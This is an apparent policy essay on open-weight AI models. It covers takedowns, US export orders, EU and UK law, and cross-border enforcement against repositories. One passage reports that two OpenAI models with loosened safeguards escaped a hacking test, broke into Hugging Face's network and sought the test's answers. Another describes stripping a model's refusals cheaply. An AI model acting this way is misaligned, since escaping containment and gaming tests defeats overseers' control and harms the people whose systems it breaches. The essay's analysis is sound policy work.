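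Governments could also apply the same rules to domestic and foreign models. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) recommends mandatory safety testing for both. If a model failed, a country could bar companies from using it in products and services sold there. Stopping people from downloading its weights from a foreign site would be much harder.

The reply about numbers also applies only to models that are expensive to build. Almost anyone with a suitable computer can train an adapter that imitates a particular person, and people who make adapters for abuse will not test them for safety first. Companies that build the underlying image models could make such abuse harder by removing sexual images from their training data, but an adapter can restore some of the model's ability to produce them.

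For frontier models, restraint by some developers may still give defenders time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* estimates that advanced open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using data from 2025, puts the gap at about a year. In that time, software companies can use closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get an open model of similar ability. The delay helps only if the companies install the repairs in time, and it does nothing about models that people have already downloaded, such as Kimi K3.

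## The case for leaving files open and acting on their use

Copies of Kimi K3 are already on other people's hard drives, where neither a takedown nor a stricter release policy can affect them. Some companies and officials would rather leave published models alone and act on what people do with them. They argue that restricting files burdens honest users more than dangerous ones, and that the law has better targets, such as the companies that run models for paying customers. A person can accept the second argument and still want Hugging Face to delete the worst uploads.

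### The open letter of July 2026

On 20 July 2026, days after K3 appeared, Axios reported signs that the US government might ban the most advanced Chinese models, in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Four days later, a group of technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter defending open weights. It had just over 25 signatories that day, including Nvidia and Meta but not OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Park's *25 Tech Giants Defend Open-Weight AI. The Two Biggest Didn’t Show*. By 2 August it had 235, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). OpenAI and Google had signed by the time Microsoft posted its August list, but Anthropic had not.

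The letter's signatories argue that open weights let a startup or a university build on an advanced model without training one or paying top prices for every task. They also argue that customers keep control of their data and can't get locked into one supplier. They concede that a developer loses control of the weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they think defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

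Supporters of open weights also compare them to open-source software, which became more secure because many people could inspect it. The comparison only partly works. A programmer can read source code, find the faulty line and publish a repair, but nobody can find a dangerous ability by reading billions of weights, and a safer version does not replace the copies that people already hold. Outsiders can still test an open model in ways that a hosted model's provider would rarely allow, such as by retraining it.

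Many of the signatories make money from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Amazon rents out the computers and Hugging Face distributes the files. Fortune (2026) asked whether the companies genuinely wanted to keep Chinese models available. Their financial interest doesn't make them wrong, but the letter contains no measurements of how much open models help defenders or attackers.

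The letter's signatories reject a prohibition on open weights, which is much broader than a takedown, and never mention what a repository should do about a particular file. Hugging Face and GitHub both signed the letter, and both remove files that break their rules.

### Who bears the cost of a restriction

Restrictions on models are mostly obeyed by people they are not meant to stop. If the United States banned a Chinese model, Hugging Face could take it down and companies with lawyers would stop using it, but a criminal could keep an old copy or download a new one from a foreign site. Tom's Hardware reported in July that downloadable weights could make an American ban nearly impossible to enforce.

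Two committees of the US House of Representatives have collected some evidence of how many lawful users a ban would affect. Their chairmen, the Republicans Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a joint report on 20 November 2026 after investigating three American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), one of these models helps Airbnb handle about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day. The delivery company DoorDash had made substantial use of 25 Chinese model families, which by its own definition meant spending at least $5,000 on running each one.

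DoorDash told the committees that replacing a model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately. A ban might therefore disrupt a large company less than the number of models it uses suggests. A startup would have fewer good substitutes. In the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The committees' chairmen want companies to stop depending on Chinese models, but acknowledged in a July letter to DoorDash that these models are cheaper and more customisable (House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026)).

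These burdens come from restricting general-purpose models. Deleting an adapter that makes fake nudes of one woman would not interrupt anybody's customer service or security research. The argument from burden is strong against a ban on Kimi or Alibaba's open Qwen models, but weak against most of the takedowns Bouchaud and Semenzin have in mind.

Advocates of open models also worry about who would decide what people may share. Willison thinks the June 2026 export order, which cut off all of Anthropic's customers from two models, made the signatories' fear of government limits on open models reasonable. A company with its own copy of an open model could have kept working because nobody can recall downloaded copies, which is also why nobody can recall a dangerous model.

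Companies might also use safety rules against their competitors. David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, wrote in July that the leading closed labs wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". An anonymous source told Axios that every three to five months, these labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models. OpenAI's signature on the letter fits poorly with that account, though a company can support open models in public and lobby for limits in private.

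### Hugging Face's own emergency

The best-known example of an open model helping defenders comes from Hugging Face. In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into part of the company's network, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads and ran code on one of the company's machines. The intruder then collected login credentials and spread to several internal computer clusters over a weekend.

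Hugging Face wanted AI to help reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Its staff first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face explained that the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai), on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left Hugging Face's systems.

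Hugging Face advised other defenders to vet a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack. It added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was passing its feedback to the providers. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, went further, saying on American television that the company could not have defended itself through a hosted service. Stan (2026), in *American models broke into Hugging Face*, notes that Delangue's enthusiasm for open models is convenient for a business that hosts them. A provider could also arrange in advance to relax its filters for verified defenders, though the defenders would have to send the provider their logs.

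The intruder turned out to be two OpenAI models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure how well they could hack, and that they escaped the test environment and went looking for the test's answers. A ban on open weights would not have prevented this attack and might have slowed the response.

But this one incident can't show how often filters obstruct defenders, or whether GLM-5.2 has helped defenders more than attackers. It is also weak evidence for keeping stripped models, whose refusals somebody has removed, online. Hugging Face named the ordinary release of GLM-5.2, which was enough for the task. A stronger case for stripped models would require a legitimate task that the ordinary release refuses.

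Even then, a professional defender might not need a ready-made copy. The House chairmen's report describes tests of a newer Zhipu model in which removing safeguards cut the refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400. A security company or an organised criminal group could afford that. Taking down copies without safeguards would mainly affect people who lack the money or skill to make their own.

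### Liability for companies that run models

Many people who use an open-weight model never download the file, because another company runs it for them. Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen through American service providers. Authorities can locate and fine such a provider, and the provider keeps control over how the model is used, which a repository loses once someone downloads the file.

The law could make that company pay for harm it should have prevented, without requiring anyone to delete the weights. The company would then have a financial reason to test a model before offering it and to watch for abuse. It could pass some of the cost on to its customers, and might drop a model whose risks exceeded its profits.

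In 2025 the White House considered a strict version of this idea. According to Axios, the proposed executive order would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who wanted to avoid stifling innovation stopped the proposal, along with several others aimed at Chinese developers. Some of those officials had left by July 2026, and pressure for restrictions was growing. In August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) still listed the order among the tools the government could use.

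Hardly any company could honestly guarantee that a large model is secure. A cautious one would stop offering Chinese models, so the order might have worked as a ban. Because the order focused on security breaches, it would also have done little for people whom a customer attacked using the model. Hosting can mean either running a model or storing its files. If the order covered storage, Hugging Face would have become liable for every Chinese model on its site, which is close to the repository policing that advocates of open files want to avoid.

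CNAS makes a milder recommendation, that the Commerce Department establish best practices for security testing by cloud companies that run models from untrusted developers. A company could follow a list of tests without having to promise that nothing will go wrong. A court could later compare the company's testing with the standard.

Liability of this kind does not reach anyone who runs the model on their own hardware. It may also fail to reach a customer who rents an empty machine from a cloud company and loads the weights onto it, since the company might see only an account and a bill.

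### Applications and payment firms

An application turns a general model into a tool for a particular job, and its advertising often states that job. A regulator can judge an app advertised for undressing people in photographs much more easily than a general image-editing model. The EU's ban on nudification tools is an example of a rule aimed at applications.

A regulator could also order Hugging Face to close an abusive Space. But its operator can reopen the app under a new name, and people who run the model at home don't need the app.

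Payment firms can put pressure on operators whom a regulator struggles to reach. A site that loses its card processor may lose most of its income, and payment processors have already made Civitai change its rules. This pressure doesn't affect free tools, and sellers can avoid it by asking for cryptocurrency. It also gives private companies power over what other people may publish. A processor that wants to avoid trouble may drop a whole site, including its lawful models, even if no court has found an offence.

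### Public buyers and disclosure

A government can also refuse to buy products that contain certain models. The House chairmen want the government to ban Chinese models in its own systems and in work done under federal contracts, allowing only limited exceptions, and to keep them out of the riskiest functions of critical infrastructure. Contractors would have to remove those models from their government work. A 2025 bill, reported by the news agency AP, had already proposed keeping Chinese AI out of federal agencies.

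Such a rule needs no control over downloads, but the buyer has to know what is inside a product. The chairmen write in the House Homeland Security Committee report that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products". Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model, and the public learned of this only when an independent developer identified it. The government has trouble with its own purchases too. In September 2026, Reuters reported that an American government website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

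*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen therefore propose a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", roughly an ingredients list for the AI in a product. These would help honest suppliers answer a buyer's questions, but a dishonest supplier could leave something off the list, and someone would have to test the product to notice.

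The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed extending disclosure to the public by requiring companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Reuters report carried by ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes this as a way to "name and shame" companies without new restrictions, and says it was unclear whether the plan was gaining support. Airbnb replied that it uses only a few Chinese models, all through approved American providers. Customers would learn from the notice where a model came from, but not whether the company had tested it or how it handled their data.

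Governments can also reduce demand for a model by helping its competitors. The committees looked at whether American companies have to choose between expensive domestic models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The chairmen want American developers of open-weight models to have access to federal computing resources and want agencies to use the resulting models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. A bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. These measures would make fewer people want the Chinese files while leaving them available, but would not stop anyone from misusing an American open model.

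One source told Axios that procurement rules, public pressure and threats of trade restrictions would be "slower and more durable" than a ban. The Entity List, a US trade blacklist, has had limited effect on files so far. Zhipu is on the list, but its newest weights are still public.

Most of the chairmen's measures protect a buyer from the model it buys. The chairmen cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. An agency can avoid that risk by buying something else, but this doesn't protect it from other people's use of the model. The chairmen's foreword describes breaches at several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A procurement rule at the banks would not have affected the attacker's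 choice of software.

### Punishment after the harm

Laws against fraud, hacking and sexual abuse apply whichever model the offender used, and they don't restrict other users. But the police usually act after somebody has been hurt, and only if they can find the offender. A person who runs a model privately leaves no record with a provider. Investigators may find traces at the victim's end, but these don't always identify anyone. When Hugging Face published its account of an intrusion, it had logs of thousands of the intruder's actions but still didn't know which model was behind them.

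A threat of punishment can prevent harm if people believe it. Suppose someone expects to make $5,000 from a fraud and has a 2% chance of paying a $100,000 fine. The expected cost is $2,000, so the fraud still looks worthwhile. The fine would outweigh the gain only if the chance rose above 5%, and it may be close to zero for an offender in a country that won't cooperate. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate may be easier to find, but probably hasn't done this calculation.

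Laws aimed at services can work earlier. A company that runs a model can refuse a request before the model produces an image or a piece of malicious software, and a regulator can close an abusive app before more people use it. Advocates of open files can fairly say that a takedown, like these laws, doesn't stop a private user who already has the model. But an earlier takedown might have kept that person from finding the model, and punishing users doesn't require a repository to keep offering it.

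The approach is least convincing when even the first case of harm would be a disaster. No fine could compensate the victims of a biological attack, and punishment might not deter an attacker who does not expect to survive. The letter's signatories want protections to follow demonstrated harms, which would be far too late for such an attack unless a controlled test counted as a demonstration. A developer can run such a test before publishing the weights. If the test reveals a serious danger and the developer publishes anyway, preventing an attack by acting on use would again depend on finding every dangerous user in time.

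## How far one country's law reaches a repository and its users

Takedown orders, rules on releasing weights and punishment for misuse all depend on a government that can enforce them. Repositories serve users worldwide, but a country's police and courts can normally enforce its laws only within its borders. A parliament can therefore pass a law about a file that its government cannot remove.

### Making rules, judging and compelling

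International lawyers divide a state's jurisdiction, or legal authority, into three powers. Prescriptive jurisdiction is the power to make rules about how people behave. Adjudicative jurisdiction is the power of a state's courts to hear and decide cases. Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to make people comply, for instance by seizing their money or arresting them.

A state's power to make rules reaches further than its other legal powers. States often regulate what their citizens do abroad, and many regulate foreign conduct that causes harm at home. Britain's Online Safety Act, which requires websites to protect users from illegal content, covers foreign sites with a significant number of British users. A court may also hear a case against a foreign company and rule against the company if it doesn't appear to defend itself.

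A country's power to enforce its laws abroad is much narrower than its power to make laws that apply there. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. A government that wants to collect a fine abroad usually has to ask a foreign court to recognise its judgment. To search a foreign office or arrest someone there, it needs help from the local authorities, who may refuse, especially if the conduct is legal in their country.

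### One file in four countries

Suppose a woman in country A uploads an adapter that makes fake nudes of a particular actress. The repository that stores it has its offices and servers in country B. A man in country C downloads the adapter and posts a copy on a second repository in country D. All four countries prohibit such files.

| Country | Whom it can compel | What it can order | What it cannot reach directly |
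|---|---|---|---|
| A | The uploader | Delete her page and her own copy | The man's copy and his repost |
| B | The first repository | Remove the file, close her account, hand over download records | Copies on users' disks and the repost |
| C | The downloader | Delete his copy and his repost | The original page |
| D | The second repository | Remove the repost, close his account, identify him if it can | The original page and copies on users' disks |

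Country A can get a file removed from a server in B by ordering the uploader, who lives in A, to delete her page. If she refuses, A can punish her, but only B can make the repository remove the file without her. In this example, A and C together could remove every copy if the man was the only person who had downloaded the adapter, but not if a thousand people in sixty countries had.

The man may also have used a false name. C would then need account records from the second repository, and only D can compel the repository to provide them. If D had no law against the adapter, it might decline to help, and the repost would stay up.

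The actress might live in a fifth country. Its laws could give her the right to have the adapter removed, but none of the people or companies involved would be there. Her government could order local internet providers to block both pages. This would keep some people in her country from downloading the adapter, but others could get around the block with a VPN, which routes their traffic through another country. The block would not stop people elsewhere who were already making fake pictures of her.

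### American export law before and after publication

On 12 June 2026, a US Commerce Department export order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide. The government had a much easier task in this case because Anthropic is an American company and controlled the only working copies that customers could use.

The Commerce Department's order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. American export law has long treated releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". The department extended that idea to people who used a model over the internet without receiving its weights.

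The department's authority to regulate remote access was doubtful. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate remote access, and Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department could not already do so. The order relied partly on a rule against helping military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet it required a licence for every foreigner in every country.

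On 26 June the department let listed "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5. By then a customer with staff in Canada had sued to overturn the order. Anthropic had complied two weeks earlier, so the order took effect worldwide before any court could decide whether it was lawful.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department had treated published weights very differently. Its AI Diffusion Rule added entry 4E091 to the list of technologies that need an export licence. The entry covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and exempted weights that a developer had published.

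Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says the practical reason for the exemption is that nobody can stop weights from spreading worldwide after publication. American export regulations also generally exclude information that anyone can obtain freely. Requiring a licence for further downloads would keep nothing secret when people abroad can get the same file from each other. Officials also judged at the time that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks.

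As a result, a developer might have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but could have published them for everyone without one. The exemption applied even at the moment of release, when the developer still held every copy and a licence requirement could have worked. That moment is the kind of chokepoint Khawam argues export controls need.

The rule has almost no practical effect today. In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it and told officials not to enforce it. In June 2026, Mayer Brown and Reddie both described it as unenforced. An American developer therefore faces no standing export rule on weights, but it could receive a letter like Anthropic's. It is unclear whether such a letter could lawfully stop the developer from publishing, partly because weights might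 count as protected speech, which Vagle considers an open question.

### Whether the United States could ban an open-weight model

Kimi K3 was outside American control from the start. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). During those eleven days, Moonshot could have kept the weights private, but it was in China, where the Commerce Department cannot compel anyone. After the release, American officials had legal power over many of the people who had the weights, but not all.

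*Where the Weight Lies*, a Lawfare article by Meyers, Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma (November 2026), examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement it. The answer depends on whom the ban is meant to stop. American companies such as Hugging Face, Amazon and Microsoft would probably obey, because they are easy to find and have a lot to lose.

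An article in Tech Policy Press makes the stronger claim that a ban would also make the weights hard for criminals to obtain. It argues that they would need either a platform like Hugging Face or rented machines from a large cloud company, and that American law covers both. This is fairly persuasive for a model as big as K3, but much less so for one that runs on a laptop. MacCarthy gives K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory.

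Even for K3, an attacker could get the file from a repository outside the United States and rent machines from a foreign company. American internet providers have no general duty to block foreign websites at the government's request. To stop the download, the government would have to create a system for blocking such sites or persuade the repository's host country to act.

A ban would also have to define which models it covers. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, asks how a ban on Chinese open models would apply to an American company that runs one on its own servers, to a version that an American startup has improved, and to a derivative hosted in Europe. US law applies to the company, but officials would first have to learn that it uses the model. For the startup's version, they would have to decide how much work makes a Chinese model American. If very little work is enough, the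 ban is easy to evade. If no amount is enough, the ban could outlaw products whose makers have spent years improving them. The US government could put pressure on the European host by threatening its American business, but only if the host does business in the United States.

Existing legal tools are poorly suited to the problem. Uren wrote in July that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List. That list mainly restricts what people may send to a company, and downloading a free file sends the company nothing. This helps explain why Zhipu's weights are still public even though the company is on the list.

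Financial sanctions could go further by forbidding Americans to deal with Moonshot at all. Hugging Face might then have to close Moonshot's account. But the statute behind most American sanctions exempts "informational materials" such as books and films, and it is uncertain whether model weights would qualify.

### China's block and China's exports

A government can block a foreign repository without the company's cooperation. In autumn 2023, Hugging Face confirmed that the Chinese government had blocked its website. The block makes the site harder to reach from China but removes nothing from it. Users in China can also use ModelScope, a repository that Alibaba launched in 2022, and Chinese authorities can order Alibaba to remove a model from it.

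The block has not kept Chinese developers off Hugging Face. By August 2026, Chinese models made up 41% of its downloads, according to Stan (2026) in *Hugging Face CEO*. Chinese companies evidently still find ways to publish where foreign customers will see their work, and their government has tolerated it.

The same year, Hugging Face removed models that imitated Xi Jinping's singing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden. One of its co-founders personally took down a Xi model. 404 Media reported that the co-founder cited the software licence and Hugging Face's rule against impersonating people without their consent. That rule seems to cover the Biden models too.

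Nobody has shown that Chinese officials asked Hugging Face for the removals or offered anything in return, though its interest in being available in China was a possible motive. Today Chinese officials could threaten more than a block. They could tell Alibaba or Moonshot to stop publishing on Hugging Face, which would then lose some of its most popular models.

TechNews' *中國擬限制外國存取先進模型，找阿里巴巴、字節跳動、智譜開會討論* (2026), citing Reuters, reported on 8 July that China's Commerce Ministry had spent a month meeting companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. They discussed restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including some unreleased ones. Later that month, Uren wrote that the possible export restrictions might extend to open-weight models.

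These talks did not stop Moonshot from publishing K3's weights on 27 July. China's October proposal on exports was narrower and concerned AI that produces malicious software or finds software flaws. If the Chinese government decided to keep a model in the country, it could enforce that decision far better than the US government could, because the developer is in China and could receive an order before publishing the weights. Like everyone else, it would have no control over copies of K3 that are already abroad.

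### European duties on hosts and modifiers

Two EU laws divide responsibility for a model on a repository. The Digital Services Act of 2022 applies mainly to the company that stores the model, and the AI Act of 2024 applies mainly to the people who develop or use AI.

Under the Digital Services Act, a host must give people an easy way to report illegal content and must tell uploaders why it restricted their files. It must also tell the authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life. Unless they are small companies, platforms that show users' uploads to the public must also have a complaints system and cooperate with certified dispute bodies like those mentioned in Hugging Face's policy. EU governments may order a host to act against a specific illegal file, but they may not require it to monitor everything it stores.

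The strictest duties, such as independent audits and yearly assessments of risks to society, apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face has 18 million users worldwide, so it is probably well below that threshold, although the law also counts people who visit without an account.

A host with no office in the EU must appoint a legal representative there, whom the authorities can hold liable. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. The representative gives a regulator someone to address within its own territory, which partly solves the problem facing the actress's country. But operators who want nothing from Europe can ignore this requirement.

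The AI Act places its main duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", the person or company that puts a model on the European market, wherever that person or company is located. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository is the provider, and hosting the file does not make the repository a provider.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers to document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, explain that free open-source models need only the policy and the summary, unless they pose "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 operations. The exemption also requires that people be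 free to use and modify the model, so posting its weights on Hugging Face is not enough to qualify.

The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Rules that took effect the same day require developers to mark AI-generated images, sound, video and text so that software can recognise them. Developers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks.

Someone who modifies a model has far fewer duties than its developer. The Commission's guidelines treat a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the change took more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, the threshold is about 3 × 10^24. Training an adapter or removing a model's refusals normally takes a tiny fraction of this. A person can therefore remove a model's safeguards without taking on any of the provider's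 duties, although the EU's ban on nudification tools and ordinary criminal law may still apply.

Enforcement abroad is weakest for open models. A provider outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it, but the AI Act exempts providers of free open-source models without systemic risk. If one of these exempt providers ignores the copyright rules, the Commission may have nobody in Europe to pursue.

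Few people on Hugging Face mention the AI Act. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues collected the public models, datasets and Spaces that users had created by 2 September 2026, a month after fines became possible. They searched the project descriptions, known as cards, for the law's name or number, and two people classified each match by hand. Of more than 4.2 million cards, 1,394 (0.033%) mentioned the law in a relevant way.

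Among the models that did, 94% came with a statement about compliance or who was responsible for it, often only a sentence or two without details. Some uploaders passed the responsibility to whoever used the model. One argued that a model was exempt because its training had used too little computing power, and wrongly attributed that threshold to the Act. The threshold appears only in the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

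The researchers also looked for discussions in which users reported violations, and found 15. One user had started ten of these, and other people had reported that user as spam in three of them. Hugging Face relies heavily on reports to moderate its site, but hardly anyone seems to be reporting breaches of the AI Act there.

The figure of 0.033% does not measure compliance, because the search missed developers who follow the law without naming it. Many of the uploads are also not general-purpose models, so the main duties don't apply to them. It is more worrying that only 66% of the models had a model card, since the card is the obvious place for the information that providers must give others.

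In at least one case, the EU's AI Act seems to have changed what a developer offered. The owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image models, told users they had officially retired both, partly "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act. Users outside Europe lost the official versions too. The law may not have been the deciding reason, because the owners were also simplifying their range of models.

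### British fines on American websites

British law on sexual deepfakes first targeted the images and has moved towards targeting the tools used to make them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. In February 2025 the government introduced a bill against image generators designed to produce child abuse material, and that December it announced a similar ban on nudification tools.

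A ban on supplying tools designed for abuse matters to repositories because the Online Safety Act requires sites to deal with illegal content. A repository can argue that a model it hosts is not illegal content when only the finished picture is illegal, but not when supplying the model is itself a crime. However, such a ban doesn't cover general image editors that can also undress people, and most of the models that Bouchaud and Semenzin tested were of this kind.

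Ofcom, the British communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act. In September 2026 it warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes (Ofcom, 2026).

In July 2025, Civitai blocked visitors from Britain, saying that the Online Safety Act was too great a burden for a small company. Ofcom had not fined it. For people in Britain who don't use a VPN, the block removed more files than individual takedowns could have, including many harmless ones. People in other countries could still use Civitai's models, including to make fakes of British women.

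Ofcom has struggled to collect money from sites that neither comply nor leave. Its head of online safety told a parliamentary committee that by 6 October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million in total (Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*). Two providers had paid their fines, which came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total. Most of the early cases involved small foreign services, so the figure is weak evidence of how a large company would respond.

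Two weeks later Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs that four of the sites that had not paid had blocked British visitors and three were still running unchanged, according to an account quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). For Ofcom, the four blocks are a partial success, because the Act exists to protect people in Britain, but the three unchanged sites are so far a failure.

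4chan is the best-known of the sites that refuse to pay. *And finally… spin your wheels*, in Scottish Legal News, reported that when Ofcom again demanded £520,000 from 4chan in July 2026, the site's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster. 4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, had also sued Ofcom in Washington, arguing that the Online Safety Act violated their constitutional right to free speech. According to the law firm Katten, they also said that Ofcom should have served its orders through the treaty under which Britain and the United States help each other with legal cases, rather than by email.

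4chan and Kiwi Farms lost their American lawsuit against Ofcom, the UK internet regulator, Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026) reported in September. But 4chan's side welcomed some of the judge's remarks. Byrne (*Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, 2026) quotes the judge as saying that 4chan claims to have no presence abroad, so Ofcom would probably have to collect the fine through American courts. Those courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and they don't have to enforce foreign penalties at all.

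Byrne treats this as settling the matter, and Dawes came close to agreeing. She told MPs that if foreign courts get in the way, there will be a point where "we have to accept that we won't be able to recover that money". But the judge did not rule on whether 4chan's constitutional arguments were correct, and Ofcom has never asked an American court to enforce one of these fines.

Ofcom can also ask a British court for "business disruption measures", orders that can make payment and advertising companies stop serving a site or make internet providers block it. According to Griffiths, these orders are less useful than they sound because Ofcom must show that the site is still breaking the rules, and an unpaid fine is not enough by itself. A site can therefore block users in Britain during the case and quietly return later.

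He has asked Parliament to consider changing both of these conditions. He also wants the law to state that an order can cover mirrors, which are copies of the same site at new addresses, without a new court application. Until it does, a repository that Ofcom managed to block could reappear under another name while lawyers prepared the next application.

### Where pressure crosses a border

Byrne says that Ofcom has sent orders to roughly 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients. He is not a neutral source, but these figures count against his own view that Ofcom is powerless in America. The other platforms may have answered for various reasons, and answering does not mean they fully complied. Still, most companies seem to prefer dealing with a foreign regulator to fighting it.

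The simplest explanation is that some companies have property in Britain, which Ofcom can send bailiffs to seize if it gets a judgment from a British court. Meta, X and TikTok went to court to challenge Ofcom's demands for data about their moderation, and lost in November 2026, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. Because they have British businesses to protect, they cannot ignore a British court as easily as 4chan can.

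A government can also question, fine or arrest a manager who works in its own capital. Hugging Face has an office in Paris, so French authorities have more direct power over it than British or Australian authorities do. Australia still persuaded Hugging Face to add to its terms a duty that applies to uploaders everywhere. A company with customers in many countries often finds it cheaper to apply one country's rule to everybody than to run separate versions of its site.

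Payment companies can put pressure on a site, as they did with Civitai, even when its staff and property are beyond a government's reach. But they have almost no leverage over a volunteer archive with no income and no named owner.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would give governments more leverage over the repository. Nvidia sells chips all over the world, so any government with a large market could threaten far more than the repository's own revenue. The deal also needs official approval. In October the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Authorities that review mergers can demand promises in return for approval, but these normally concern competition and would be an unusual way to regulate harmful models.

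A government that uses its power too freely may lose some of it. According to Lawfare, the order against Anthropic damaged trust in American companies abroad, and that trust will be hard to rebuild. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers around the world to rely on open weights. Customers who take that advice have the model as a file, so Washington cannot switch it off as it could a hosted service.

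Several disputes and bills could soon make the limits clearer. If Ofcom tried to collect a fine in the United States, that would test the judge's remarks about 4chan. Congress might resolve the question first with the GRANITE Act or the HOMEFRONT Act, two bills under consideration that would let Americans sue foreign regulators over such orders. The Remote Access Security Act or the case against the Anthropic order could settle whether using a hosted model from abroad counts as an export.

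None of these would establish whether the United States can force a repository to remove weights that are lawful to possess. That would take a removal order and a court ruling on the free-speech objection. Governments are also unlikely to cooperate quickly, since *Beyond the Binary* found no commonly adopted standards for when or how developers should release advanced models openly. A country asked to help enforce another's ban may not agree that the model is dangerous.

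Data could resolve some of the uncertainty about users' behaviour without a court. Civitai could compare British downloads before its block with downloads from all countries afterwards, and look for accounts that suddenly appeared to move abroad. If most British users disappeared from its records, a country block would be more effective than its critics assume, at least against people who had no other repository in mind.

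## Whether licences and terms of use bind people who hold a copy

A developer can set rules for its model without a government by publishing the weights under a licence that forbids certain uses. Anyone in the world who accepts the licence has promised to obey it, even if their country has no law against those uses. Collecting damages abroad would still be difficult. The main weakness is that many people get the file without accepting any terms.

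A model on Hugging Face is subject to both the site's terms and the model's licence. The terms are an agreement between Hugging Face and each account holder, and the company can enforce them on its site without going to court. The licence comes from the developer and covers what people do with the file after they download it. The site's terms also forbid breaching a model's licence.

### One copy in three hands

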